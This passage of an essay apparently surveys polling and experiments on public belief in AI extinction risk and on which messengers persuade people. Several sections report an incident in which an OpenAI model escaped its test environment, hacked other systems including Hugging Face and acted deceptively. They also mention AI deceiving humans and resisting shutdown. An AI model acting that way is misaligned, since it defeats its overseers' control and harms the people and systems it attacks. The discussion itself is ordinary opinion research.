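The 27% figure is the best guide to how many people expect the outcome doomers warn about, and the 73% figure is the best guide to how many are willing to take it seriously. By either measure, the idea is no longer limited to a few eccentrics.

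### What moved, and when

Following one question over time is a safer way to look for changes in opinion. The Pew Research Center, a nonprofit, has asked the same question every year since 2021, most recently for McClain and Park's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026). In April 2023, YouGov began asking about AI and the end of the human race (YouGov, 2023). Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports a series that Gallup runs with Bentley University, and Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) gives Quinnipiac's earlier results.

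| Share of Americans who … | Results |
|---|---|
| are more concerned than excited about AI in daily life (Pew) | 37% (2021), 38% (2022), 52% (2023), 51% (2024), 50% (2025), 52% (June 2026) |
| are very or somewhat concerned that AI will end the human race (YouGov) | 46% (April 2023), 43% (November 2023), 36% (late 2024), 37% (March 2025), 43% (June 2025) |
| think AI does more harm than good (Gallup) | 40% (2023), 31% (2025), 39% (2026) |
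| think AI will do more harm than good in their daily lives (Quinnipiac) | 44% (April 2025), 55% (March 2026), 53% (September 2026) |

Pew's big jump came between December 2022 and the summer of 2023. The pause letter, Geoffrey Hinton's departure from Google and the extinction statement all came in those months, but millions of people also tried ChatGPT for the first time then. YouGov (2023) found a similar jump in Britain that year, when the share naming AI as a top threat to human survival suddenly rose by 10 points after six years of tracking.

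The extinction question helps separate these causes. YouGov first asked it on April 3, 2023, days after reporters in the White House briefing room had laughed at a line about everyone dying. Of some 20,000 Americans, 46% were already concerned. Hinton and the hundreds of experts who signed the extinction statement spoke out in the following two months. YouGov found 43% concerned in November, and the figure was 36% a year later, according to MarketingProfs, a marketing publication. If eminent messengers raised public concern, the effect faded within months, as the effects of credible sources did in the experiments. But the April figure may be inflated, because the question came last of three, after one about pausing AI development.

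Concern then recovered without any comparable warning. YouGov (2025) measured a rise from 37% to 43% between March and June 2025, and Quinnipiac's measure rose 11 points in the year to March 2026. Both increases came before OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face and Coxon resigned.

Public opinion of AI seems to have changed less in September 2026 than the headlines suggest. The share of Americans who expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives was 55% in March and 53% at the end of September. That question is a poor test of belief in extinction risk because it covers only daily life, and other polls did find more alarm. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports growing concern in a survey from September 18 to 21, and YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* reports a similar trend in Britain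 after that month's warnings. The warnings most likely made people more aware of one particular danger without changing their overall opinion of AI, which was already bad.

Young adults' views changed the most. Pew found that the share of Americans under 30 who were more concerned than excited about AI rose from 39% in 2024 to 55% in 2026, while the share among people aged 50 to 64 fell from 56% to 47%. Over the same two years, the share of under-30s who expect AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 61% to 73%. This fits the view that people were reacting more to their own prospects than to warnings about extinction, although young people may also have seen more of those warnings online.

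### Whom people trust about AI

Headlines about "trust in AI" usually refer to trust in the technology. YouGov (2026), for example, found in the spring that 64% of Americans had little or no trust in AI to make ethical decisions. Fewer polls measure whom people trust to tell them about AI's dangers, and some of those that do come from groups with a stake in the results.

The Future of Life Institute, which organized the 2023 pause letter, published Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a survey of 2,000 adults. The polling firm Morning Consult conducted the Washington AI Network's *New Survey on AI of 1,500+ U.S. Adults Finds a Sharp Divide* (2026), which was released for a gala whose sponsors included Anthropic, Microsoft and Nvidia.

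| Poll | Who was behind it | What it found |
|---|---|---|
| Bryson Gillette, September–October 2025 | Future of Life Institute | For guidance on AI safety, people most trust university AI researchers, followed by international bodies, AI researchers at nonprofits and independent technology journalists. One in five trust nobody. |
| Washington AI Network, May 2026 | A forum whose gala had AI companies among its sponsors | 54% trust independent scientists "a lot" or "some" to make decisions about AI. 13% trust AI company chief executives "a lot", and 34% "not at all". |
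| Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | Quinnipiac University | 3% have a lot of trust in the leaders of AI companies, 21% some, 29% not so much and 45% none. |
| Politico, in Landymore, September 2026 | Politico | 26% think AI leaders' warnings about existential risk are a marketing stunt. |

The institute wants AI development to slow down and the gala's sponsors included several companies that sell AI, yet both polls ranked scientists first. That agreement makes the ranking more believable than either poll would alone. It's harder to say whether trust in the executives fell over the summer of 2026, because the pollsters asked different questions. The share of respondents with no trust at all was 34% in May and 45% in September.

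Nonprofit AI researchers, the group on the institute's list closest to the AI safety movement, came third. So the rationalists' reputation among journalists, whatever it is, has not made the public distrust nonprofit AI researchers as a whole. Most respondents had presumably never heard of LessWrong, and might have answered differently if the pollsters had described its members.

The institute's survey also scored respondents on their knowledge of AI. Among those with high scores, 79% thought possible extinction was a good reason not to develop superhuman AI, compared with 48% of those with low scores. But the scores partly measure exposure to the movement's own arguments. Respondents got credit for saying that AI can already deceive humans and act to prevent its own shutdown, which someone who follows the safety debate would get right. The gap therefore doesn't necessarily show that informed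 people find the argument more persuasive.

### Believing a warning from people you distrust

Distrust of the companies may be one reason people worry about AI, since people who think a powerful technology is being built by the reckless or greedy have more cause to fear it. Consistent with this, in the institute's survey, 30% of people very concerned about AI's long-term impact trusted nobody for guidance on AI safety, compared with about 20% of all adults. In the Washington AI Network poll, the heaviest AI users trusted an AI chief executive's judgment on regulation more than their member of Congress's, by 44% to 34%. The public as a whole trusted their member of Congress more, by 34% to 26%, with 40% unsure. These polls don't show whether the distrust or the worry came first.

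People may also distrust the executives in general but believe this particular statement, as they did with the criminal who argued for stronger courts. Only 26% in the Politico poll thought the warnings were marketing, while nearly three times that share in the Quinnipiac poll distrusted the leaders giving them. The other 74% includes people with no opinion, so not all of them think the executives are sincere. A pollster could test this explanation by comparing how worried people are in each group.

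Or the belief may not have come from the executives. Many Americans were worried about extinction before the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed the extinction statement, and films had depicted murderous machines for decades. In an Associated Press article that Fortune reprinted as *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), a Minnesota truck driver interviewed about AI brought up *The Terminator* and said, "People relate to that."

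The best evidence that worry about AI does not depend on trusting experts is a University of Wisconsin-Madison survey of 2,519 adults in October 2025. *U.S. public attitudes on artificial intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) divided people by how much authority they grant to science, a measure that combines trust in scientific knowledge, deference to scientists and confidence that science benefits society. Among those who grant it the least, 53% saw AI as very or extremely risky for society, compared with 48% of those who grant it the most. The groups differed more on expected benefits, with only 18% of the first group expecting AI to be mostly or extremely beneficial, compared with 37% of the second. People seem to need some trust in experts to believe in AI's benefits but not to believe in its dangers. The question was about risk in general, so answers about extinction could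 be different.

### Why people rejected the extinction statement

Rethink Priorities, a research group with close ties to effective altruism, asked Americans in 2023 about the extinction statement. About 59% agreed and 26% disagreed. The group then analyzed the written reasons of those who disagreed.

The most common reason, which 36% gave, was that other problems, often climate change, mattered more. Another 23% rejected the idea that AI would cause extinction, and about 9% thought people would keep AI under control. None of these reasons was about the scientists and executives who had signed.

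That counts against the idea that most ordinary skeptics were reacting to the messengers, but people's stated reasons are limited evidence. The students who trusted Robert Oppenheimer more than *Pravda* would probably have said that they had judged the article on submarines itself. Someone who finds extinction absurd may have picked up that impression from years of jokes about it, without connecting it to the people the jokes mocked.

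The largest group of objectors refused to give the warning priority, but they did not necessarily disbelieve it.

### Worried, but not voting on it

AI ranked low among voters' concerns in the summer of 2026. In a poll for the news outlet Puck, *July 2026 Voter Omnibus Topline* (2026), 4% of voters named it as the first or second most important issue facing the country, compared with 8% for crime and 6% for the environment and climate change. The Argument had put AI at 6% a few weeks earlier.

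Believing that AI was likely to cause extinction hardly affected this ranking. According to Jain, 25% of voters thought AI was likely to cause extinction but did not list it among their top two issues. Since 27% thought extinction was likely, only about 7% of them (2 in 27) did list AI. That is barely more than the 6% of all voters who listed it, and rounding could easily explain the difference.

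People may expect the end of humanity and still care more about prices for several reasons. Some of the 27% may have agreed with the statement without thinking about it much. Jain argues that voters treat a danger as theoretical until they see it in their own lives, and compares AI to abortion, where opinion shifted against Republicans only after the Supreme Court overturned *Roe v. Wade*. Others may think nothing can be done. The Minnesota truck driver said he had no way to control where AI was going, and in the institute's survey two-thirds of adults expected someone to develop superhuman AI. Better messengers might reduce this hopelessness if they made a solution look possible, but they would do little to persuade people who are waiting to see the danger for themselves.

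In November 2023, as the British government hosted a summit on AI safety, YouGov's *Public attitudes on artificial intelligence tend to be neutral to pessimistic* reported that 18% of Britons thought first of humanity's survival when AI came up, while 50% thought of everyday life, such as jobs. Despite the news about AI, these figures had hardly changed since the previous survey.

Support for policy is far broader than belief in extinction. In the September 2026 Quinnipiac poll, 86% wanted companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development. Support for an outright halt depends on how the pollster puts it:

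- Just under two-thirds supported an immediate pause until safety is proven, in the Future of Life Institute's survey.
- 48% agreed that AI was advanced enough to pause development, in Politico's.
- 30% chose stopping powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety, in Quinnipiac's, which also offered slowing down as an option. That was more popular, at 47%.

The institute campaigns for a pause, and its survey gave the highest figure. The question wording and answer options could explain that without deliberate bias, but campaigners who quote only the highest figure give a misleading picture.

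### Did a party gap open in 2026?

Until late 2025, polls showed almost no difference between the parties on the danger of AI. In an August 2025 YouGov survey, 12% of Democrats and 18% of Republicans put AI among the most likely causes of extinction, a difference that could be due to chance. For climate change, the figures were 56% and 12%. In October 2025, Clearer Thinking, a website that publishes psychology research, found that political alignment had no significant effect on overall concern about AI. Researchers at the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center reported in *PNAS Nexus* in 2025 that Americans viewed AI scientists more negatively than climate scientists, mainly because they feared unintended consequences, but that views of AI scientists were less politicized.

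The table follows the gap through 2026. Because the questions differ, only the first and sixth rows can be compared directly.

| Date | Question | Democrats or liberals | Republicans or conservatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Concerned that AI will end humanity (YouGov) | 42% | 45% |
| October 2025 | AI very or extremely risky for society (Eom and colleagues) | 49% | 47% |
| Spring 2026 | Concerned that a technology will end the human race (YouGov) | 46% | 37% |
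| May 2026 | AI is developing too fast (YouGov) | 77% | 68% |
| September 2026 | At least a moderate chance that AI destroys humanity (Politico) | 70% of Harris voters | 60% of Trump voters |
| 2026 | Concerned that AI will end humanity (YouGov) | 61% | 44% |
| September 2026 | Risks of AI are very serious (YouGov) | 53% | 29% |
| October 2026 | AI is developing too fast (Fortune, for AP-NORC) | about 75% | about 50% |

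A gap opened between liberals and conservatives in concern about AI ending humanity. The strongest evidence is YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, which compares answers to the same question and shows that concern rose by 19 points among liberals and fell by one point among conservatives. The other polls suggest that the gap was around 9 points by the spring of 2026 and wider by the fall.

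President Trump's posts calling the danger a hoax probably contributed to the later growth of the gap between the parties. In May, 68% of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast, but only about half did in October, after those posts, while the share of Democrats hardly changed. Different organizations ran the polls, so their methods may explain some of the drop, but a difference in method would normally lower the figures for both parties. The posts can't have caused the whole gap, because it already existed in the spring.

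Conservatives worry about AI ending humanity about as much as they did in 2023, so there is little sign that the people giving the warnings drove them away. On climate change, by contrast, the share of Republicans who saw solid evidence of warming fell by almost half in under three years. Liberals became more worried about AI, perhaps partly because a president they distrust is in charge of the response. In the AP-NORC poll, 67% of adults disapproved of Trump's handling of AI. Identity-protective cognition could explain the shift, but so could a reasonable fear of what an administration opposed to regulation might allow.

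Voters also don't yet see AI as either party's issue. In a Fox News poll in April 2026, 51% of voters thought Democrats would handle AI better and 46% thought Republicans would, a difference within the margin of error. Six months later, the AP-NORC poll again found that few Americans thought either party had an advantage, and most Republicans and most Democrats agreed that the government should keep AI under human control.

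## Would other messengers or milder messages win more acceptance?

Polls show that many Americans worry about AI but don't trust the executives who warn about it. Finding out how many more would worry if someone else gave the warning requires an experiment. Few researchers have run such experiments on AI, and those who have mostly compared one respectable source with another.

### The same message from different sources

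*Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, 2025), a paper from the IZA institute, reports the largest of these experiments, with 2,142 Americans recruited online. Some read that AI could cut energy use in buildings, others read that its electricity use could rival that of entire countries, and a control group read neither text. Each text credited its claims to either a scientist's work or a news article. Everyone then rated AI's effect on the environment from −100 to 100. The control group averaged 8.5, and the table shows how much each text shifted that average.

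| Text | Credited to a scientist | Credited to the news |
|---|---|---|
| AI can save energy | +20.4 | +20.7 |
| AI uses a huge amount of energy | −28.4 | −30.4 |

The content of the message moved opinions by 20 to 30 points, and its source moved them by 2 at most. Brodeur and colleagues measured many outcomes, and the source made a significant difference to only one, how much people wanted an AI-enabled refrigerator. With that many comparisons, chance alone could easily produce one such result.

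This was a weak test, however, because the versions differed by only a few words. The news article was also about scientists' findings, so readers of both versions may have felt that scientists stood behind the claim. Few people would ridicule either source. The experiment therefore suggests that replacing a journalist with a scientist gains little acceptance, but it did not test whether a disreputable source would reduce acceptance. People who read about AI's electricity use also became about 10 points more pessimistic about AI's effect on humanity in general, so worry about one harm may spread to others.

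A Chinese experiment used a wider range of sources (Zhang, 2026, *Data for: Who Defines the Risks of Artificial Intelligence?*). In April 2026, Zhang showed 635 adults a mock post on the social media site Weibo describing a risk from AI. The post was attributed to an AI, scientists, the government, AI companies, traditional media or popular science influencers. Participants had to look at it for 40 seconds, then rated its credibility and their own trust in AI and fear of it. Zhang released the raw data in June without reporting the results. With about 106 people per source, the experiment could reliably detect only differences between two sources of about *d* = 0.39 or larger, which is roughly the average effect in the classic experiments on source credibility.

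In Field's experiment on AI experts, neither Stuart Russell nor two less conventional authors shifted opinions significantly. That experiment was even smaller, and each author's text was different.

The closest thing to a comparison between an eccentric advocate and a conventional one comes from the Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch nonprofit that tries to raise public awareness of threats to humanity. In April 2023 it ran seven surveys of 50 Americans each. Participants estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century and rated their concern from 0 to 10, then read or watched one news item and answered again. Two of the items were *Time* articles, one by Eliezer Yudkowsky calling for a worldwide shutdown and the other by Roman Yampolskiy, a computer science professor, and Otto Barten, who runs the Observatory.

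| Item | Rise in average estimate of extinction (points) | Rise in average concern (0–10) |
|---|---|---|
| *Time*, Yudkowsky | 11 | 1.3 |
| CNN | 9 | 1.5 |
| CNBC | 9 | 1.3 |
| *The Economist* | 8 | 1.5 |
| Fox News, video | 8 | 0.7 |
| Fox News, article | 4 | 0.9 |
| *Time*, Barten and Yampolskiy | 4 | 1.3 |

Yudkowsky's article raised the estimates most and the professor's article tied for least, although both appeared in the same magazine. That is some evidence against the idea that Yudkowsky repels ordinary readers. But with only 50 people per item, one person going from 0 to 100 raises the average by 2 points. The two articles also raised concern by the same amount. Their content differed too, and Yudkowsky's was blunter. Most of the readers had probably never heard of him, so the survey can't show how his reputation affects people who know it.

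The Existential Risk Observatory concluded that trusted outlets persuade people more. Over 80% of participants had some trust in *Time*, CNN, CNBC and *The Economist*, compared with about 58% for Fox News, whose items raised concern least. But the Fox video did as well as *The Economist* at raising participants' estimates of extinction risk.

Advocates have argued about their image for more than a decade, but no experiment seems to have tested the same warning about extinction under the names of an eccentric advocate and a conventional one. Such an experiment would be easy to run. One group would read that the author was a tenured professor, another would read that he was a self-taught writer of Harry Potter fan fiction, and a control group would read no warning. Brodeur and colleagues calculated that they needed 394 people per group to detect a small effect (*d* = 0.20), and they paid each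 participant 75 cents. With three groups of that size and the same pay, payments to participants would total less than $900.

### When the messenger is the argument

People who warn about AI often support their arguments by citing eminent people who agree with them, but tests of this approach have been discouraging.

In 2024, Katja Grace's group, AI Impacts, ran a quick poll called *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*. Americans estimated the chance that advanced AI would cause extinction or substantially disempower humanity, read one of eleven texts, and estimated again. The argument from expert opinion did worst, which Grace found interesting because people constantly use it in public.

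A reader of the post offered a plausible explanation. The text said that experts gave extinction a substantial probability, "e.g. 5%", while the median participant had started at 11%. People who learn that experts are less worried than they are may reasonably become less worried. Each argument also had only about 45 readers, so the ranking is uncertain. *How Scientific Consensus Messaging Promotes Public Support for Socially Good AI* (2026) reports two experiments in which messages about scientific agreement increased support for AI. Expert agreement may therefore be more persuasive when experts endorse a clear position than when they give a small probability.

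Liberals found an appeal to AI executives' worries fairly convincing, but conservatives did not, according to Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026). Engagious, a message-testing firm, played scripts to groups of conservatives and liberals, who turned a dial to show their reactions as they listened. In late July, listeners heard that people should worry about catastrophe because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei did.

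By August, the full extent of the attack on Hugging Face was public. Engagious replaced the three executives with a simple account of how OpenAI's model had escaped its test environment, hacked others and acted deceptively. The firm reported that listeners no longer dismissed catastrophe as implausible fearmongering, and that many were horrified. Most had not heard of the incident before.

The firm doesn't give the number of participants or their scores, and it also changed other parts of the script. The August version, for example, conceded that the danger sounded like science fiction. So the tests can't show how much of the gain came from the incident. They do suggest that a warning can succeed without a prominent messenger if it describes something that has happened. Participants in July also supported six proposed policies, such as mandatory incident reporting by companies, whether or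 not they worried about catastrophe. Advocates who only want those policies may not need to persuade people about extinction.

### What a milder message gains and loses

Political scientists at the University of Zurich, including Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, tested whether talk of extinction distracts people from present harms in three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants saw headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, while others saw headlines about its present harms or its benefits, according to Neuroscience News' *People Worry More About Today’s AI Harms Than Future Catastrophes*. The catastrophic headlines made people more concerned about catastrophe without reducing their concern about present harms such as bias and job losses. Participants still worried much more about the present harms.

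Frightening headlines raise concern about catastrophe even without a famous name attached, and the distraction argument looks weak as a claim about public opinion. It could still be true of politicians, who have limited time to write laws. The experiments also can't show what happens after months of such headlines.

Getting people to act is harder. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes, on 1,063 Americans in October 2025. In each of 15 rounds, participants saw four messages and chose the ones most and least likely to make them do something, such as sign a petition or contact a representative. Messages about jobs did best, and messages about children also did well. Extinction came last, behind inequality, mental health and weapons of mass destruction.

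This method only ranks messages against one another, so one would come last even if they all persuaded people, and nobody asked the participants whether they believed the warnings. The paper's abstract also overstates the result by calling existential risk the lowest-performing theme across all demographics, since people aged 18 to 24 ranked it fourth out of six. Two of the four authors work at the Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing specialists focused on AI safety, which had already argued for talking about everyday harms. Still, the ranking is consistent with polls in which hardly anyone who expects extinction names AI as a top issue.

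Trippenbach and colleagues offer three psychological explanations. People avoid thinking about their own death, underestimate exponential growth, and engage less with dangers unconnected to their own lives. The researchers acknowledge that they have no direct evidence that any of this applies to AI. The claim about death also fits poorly with research on frightening messages, most of it about health, which found that they reliably made people's attitudes more favorable to what was recommended. A simpler explanation is that most people think losing a job is much more likely than extinction.

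Their remedy is to campaign on jobs, children and relationships, hoping that laws passed for those reasons will also guard against catastrophe. Outrage over teenagers who killed themselves after talking to chatbots could, for example, lead to mandatory safety testing and independent audits. They concede that lawmakers might stop at age limits for chatbots, which would do nothing about superintelligence. Opponents could also accuse the campaigners of hiding their real concern. People who joined to protect their children might then feel misled, even if they liked the policies.

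### Do the arguments persuade people at all?

Even people who hear the case for extinction risk may not change their minds much. In the largest of the AI Impacts polls, with 500 people, 20% raised their estimates after reading an argument, 15% lowered them and the rest did not change them. The average estimate rose by about 1.3 points. One of the eleven texts was a control that argued only that AI might contribute a lot to music production, though the pollsters introduced it as an argument that AI might threaten humanity. People found it more compelling than most of the real arguments. It ranked third from last at raising estimates, ahead of two real arguments.

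This suggests that some of the change in such polls has little to do with the reasoning. In a small first round, the texts also listed counterarguments, and 21 people lowered their estimates while 7 raised them.

Before-and-after surveys without a control group tend to find larger effects. In an earlier study, the Existential Risk Observatory showed news items about AI to 500 Americans and Dutch people in groups of 50, and their average estimate of the probability of extinction rose from 13.5% to 20.3%. *Effective AI Outreach* describes a pilot in which 79% of participants said they had become more concerned about catastrophic risks after about three minutes of educational material. Asking people whether a lesson has made them more concerned invites them to say yes, and neither study can distinguish people who were persuaded from people who were being polite.

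The same problem affects *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026), a survey of people at a Harvard University lecture on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in March 2026. Nate Soares co-wrote both the book and the study and gave the lecture. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physics teacher, moderated and raised counterarguments. The median estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or permanent disempowerment, if companies were mostly free to proceed, rose from 50% before the event to 70% after it.

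The median makes the change look large because participants chose from ranges of probability, and it moved from the range around 50% to the one around 70%. The average rose only about 6 points, from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 61% of participants did not change their answer.

The audience had chosen to attend an event about a book with that title. Their median estimate beforehand was ten times the 5% that AI researchers gave in response to a similar question from Grace's group in 2023, and 93% already agreed that reducing the risk should be a global priority. People who thought Soares was a crank probably stayed home, so the study probably excludes those who matter most for judging how a messenger's image affects acceptance. About 180 people attended, but only 89 completed both surveys, and 40 others answered beforehand but not afterward. If some of those 40 left because they were unimpressed, the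 results exaggerate how persuasive the event was.

Of the 15 people in the audience who had heard only a little about the subject, 60% raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the 10 who called themselves experts, none raised their estimates and two lowered them. People who already have a view are harder to persuade, as in the source credibility experiments. Kestin and Soares acknowledge that the expert group is too small to support firm conclusions and that people may have felt pressure to agree with the speaker. Still, the study shows that when an audience is willing to listen, a speaker can say plainly that everyone may die and not drive newcomers away.

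### Spending weirdness points

People who warn about AI have long disagreed about how odd they can sound and still be taken seriously. In a 2014 post on LessWrong, Peter Wildeford, who later co-founded Rethink Priorities, argued that everyone has a limited number of "weirdness points", so a person who dresses strangely and holds five unpopular opinions won't get a hearing for any of them. Wildeford advised people to look conventional, pick the unusual idea that matters most, and ask for a more ordinary policy when it would do nearly as much good.

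Wildeford's idea resembles *idiosyncrasy credit*, the psychologist Edwin Hollander's 1958 term for the standing that people earn in a group through competence and conformity, and can later use up by breaking its norms. It also fits the experiments in which breaking a norm helped an established professor. Some AI safety advocates apply the same reasoning to protests. *The sorry state of AI X-risk advocacy* warns that people may first hear of the danger from "those crazy fringe protestors", which would gravely damage every later attempt to persuade them.

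Soares takes the opposite view in "A Case for Courage", a 2025 essay. He thinks people who work on AI should say what they believe about the danger, including in meetings with politicians. In his view, listeners notice when a speaker is embarrassed about the idea of extinction and learn to treat it as shameful too. As evidence, he cites endorsements of his book by people outside the movement, such as former national security officials. This evidence is weak because authors don't usually hear from readers who gave up on their book early.

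The two positions conflict less than they seem to. Wildeford wanted people to save their weirdness points for the idea that matters most, and for Soares that idea is extinction. An advocate who wears a good suit, says AI could kill everyone, and says nothing odd about other subjects follows both men's advice. Their advice differs when someone suggests replacing the extinction claim with a milder one.

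Jeffrey Ladish, who left Anthropic and founded the research group Palisade Research, told a gathering of video creators to avoid technical terms because nobody outside the field understands them, but he tells strangers in bars and airports "I think we might all die." The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that people usually want to hear more. Their interest doesn't show that they believe him, since a surprising remark is a good way to start a conversation.

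No experiment has directly tested Soares's claim about embarrassment by having one actor give the same warning both confidently and apologetically. The Engagious script that admitted the danger sounded like science fiction comes closest, but admitting that an idea sounds strange is different from being ashamed of it. Participants responded to the script by naming movies such as *2001: A Space Odyssey* as familiar reference points. The firm added the Hugging Face story at the same time, so the effect of the admission alone is unknown.

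### Do radicals help or hurt the moderates?

Research on protest is a better test of the fear that extreme advocates will discredit everyone else. Matthew Feinberg, Robb Willer and Chloe Kovacheff (2020) expanded the earlier set of experiments on extreme protest tactics to six, covering causes from animal rights to opposition to abortion. People supported a movement less when its members blocked highways or damaged property. In five of the six experiments, they also supported the cause itself less. If this carries over to AI, members of Stop AI who chain themselves to OpenAI's gates probably lose supporters for their group and may lose some for regulation.

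However, radicals in a movement can make its other factions look reasonable. Brent Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022) ran two experiments with 2,772 people, one on animal rights and one on climate change. Everyone got the same description of a moderate group, but the description of the movement's other group varied. When the other group used radical tactics such as destroying property, people saw the moderates as less radical, identified with them more and supported them more. Radical goals without radical tactics did not produce this *radical flank effect*.

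That last finding matters for AI because Yudkowsky and Soares want something radical, a worldwide halt, but pursue it through books and lectures. On this evidence, moderate groups are unlikely to look better merely because others make extreme demands. They might benefit from contrast with Stop AI, which uses disruptive tactics.

A British case suggests that this can happen outside the laboratory. In November 2022, members of Just Stop Oil, a climate group that most Britons disliked, spent a week climbing structures above the motorway around London to block traffic. Markus Ostarek and colleagues (2024) surveyed 1,415 people before and after. Those who became more aware of Just Stop Oil also came to support and identify more with Friends of the Earth, a long-established environmental group. This is only a correlation. The news that made people notice the protesters might also have reminded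 them of the environment generally. A survey around the group's protests earlier that year had found no loss of support for climate policy.

Friends of the Earth had been campaigning in Britain for half a century, so people could easily tell it apart from Just Stop Oil. No moderate AI safety group is nearly as well known. If the public sees everyone who worries about extinction as a "doomer", a disruptive protest would hurt all of them, and moderates would not benefit from a contrast with the radicals. Critics who use the label broadly therefore make radical tactics more harmful to moderates.

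These experiments measured support for groups and causes, not belief in factual claims. Someone who dislikes Just Stop Oil can still think the planet is warming. The findings are therefore more relevant to whether people will sign a petition or back a law on AI than to whether they think AI is dangerous.

### A prince, a pope and Steve Bannon

Since 2025, campaigners have tried using different messengers. The most ambitious attempt was the Future of Life Institute's October 2025 statement, which called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. The signatories included Prince Harry and Meghan, the conservative broadcasters Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck, the retired admiral Mike Mullen, the musician will.i.am and five Nobel laureates (Hardin, 2026, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers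 and Artists Call for a Prohibition*). Johnnie Moore, an evangelical leader and early supporter of President Trump, also signed.

The list makes sense as a response to how climate change became a partisan issue. A movement whose supporters include both Bannon and Susan Rice is hard to present as belonging to one party, and conservatives can hear the warning from one of their own. The movement is also harder to dismiss as odd, because hardly any of the signatories belong to the rationalist community.

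The statement's effect on opinion is hard to find. The institute's poll came out the same day as the statement, so it measured opinion before anyone could have reacted. Over the following year, liberals became much more worried about AI ending humanity, while conservatives stayed about where they had been in 2023. The conservative signatories produced no visible surge in concern among conservatives, though they might have prevented a decline.

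The statement also didn't change policy in Washington. According to Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban*, White House officials had recently dismissed existential risk and accused an Anthropic executive of fear-mongering. (The Future of Life Institute is a donor to Transformer's publisher.) The bill to ban superintelligence that reached Congress eleven months after the statement came from Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar, both on the left.

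Famous signatories also risk looking staged. Few people think a prince knows much about machine learning, and Hardin's press release prints two slightly different versions of the same remark by Prince Harry, which may add to any suspicion that publicists wrote it. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, damaged its case more by saying that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". He counted everyone except the 5% who supported unregulated development, so the figure includes people who only want some rules.

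A broad coalition may also soften its claims so that its members stay together. Stuart Russell, who signed the proposal, said it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", though the text calls for a prohibition. Readers could reasonably wonder which version the signatories had agreed to.

Pope Leo XIV reached a different audience. The Vatican's *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026) is about "safeguarding the human person in the time of Artificial Intelligence". The pope signed it on May 15, 135 years to the day after Leo XIII's encyclical on the rights of workers, and PBS's *Pope calls for robust regulation of AI* places it in the tradition of Catholic social teaching that Leo XIII began. Technology leaders and policymakers, including Bill Gates, were still endorsing the encyclical three months after its release, McLellan (2026) reported in the *National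 Catholic Reporter* article *Bill Gates and Silicon Valley congressman latest to endorse pope's AI encyclical*.

But the encyclical left out the warning that the AI safety movement most wanted people to hear, about the existential risk from a misaligned superintelligence. Haggstrom, in *Pope Leo XIV is concerned about AI*, praises it as a basis for alliances against big technology companies but faults it for "the absence of any discussion at all" of that risk. Transformer's *What the Pope got wrong* calls the encyclical's language soft compared with a Vatican document of January 2025, which had discussed human-level AI and catastrophic risk. Gates's endorsement therefore supports regulation and human dignity, but it can't count as acceptance of the extinction argument.

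In September, the pope told reporters, in response to Trump, that people should take the experts' concerns seriously. This came closer to the safety movement's warning than the encyclical had. Nobody seems to have polled Catholics before and after either statement, so their effect on belief is unknown.

The launch of the encyclical also shows how hard it is to find a messenger with no ties to the industry. One of the most anticipated speakers was Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, according to the US Catholic bishops' conference article *In first encyclical, Pope Leo urges world to 'disarm' AI*. Church leaders had by then been meeting technology executives for nearly a decade. Critics who think the industry invented the story of AI doom could point to Olah's presence, but the encyclical never mentions that story, so it is poor evidence for their theory.

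### Paying people whom audiences already like

Unlike scientists or princes, online creators have an audience that has chosen to watch them regularly. ControlAI, a British nonprofit, got just over 8,000 views for all the videos on its own YouTube channel in 2025 and early 2026, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. One video it paid another creator to make got 1.6 million, and an episode of the science show *SciShow* it sponsored got 1.8 million. The Future of Life Institute has funded 30 media projects and planned to spend $100,000 a month. An eight-week fellowship in Berkeley required experienced creators, including one who had made videos about books, to devote 60% of their output to AI's effects on society.

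This is the clearest gain that any change of messenger has produced, but it shows only that more people heard the warning, not that they believed it. The Existential Risk Observatory found in its surveys that videos raised people's estimates of extinction risk more than articles did, but that people trusted mainstream outlets more than YouTube channels.

Some of the new messengers reach people the rationalists never did. Janet Oganah, a TikTok creator born in Kenya, has an audience that is about 70% women and includes many people in East Africa and the African diaspora. She mostly covers AI's effects on work. Like many of the sponsored videos, hers may build concern about AI without mentioning extinction.

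Payment weakens the signal, because a speaker gives up nothing by repeating a paid message. Viewers can distrust a sponsored warning for the same reason doctors distrust drug trials funded by the manufacturer. Spending on creators also gives the political committees that campaign against "doomers" something specific to criticize.

Hank Green, the host most associated with *SciShow*, avoids some of that suspicion by being open about his doubts. He has also interviewed, without sponsorship, critics of AI hype and a co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He says he takes all these views seriously but leans toward thinking "it's silly to think AI would kill us," so his viewers have heard the warning from someone they like who doubts it.
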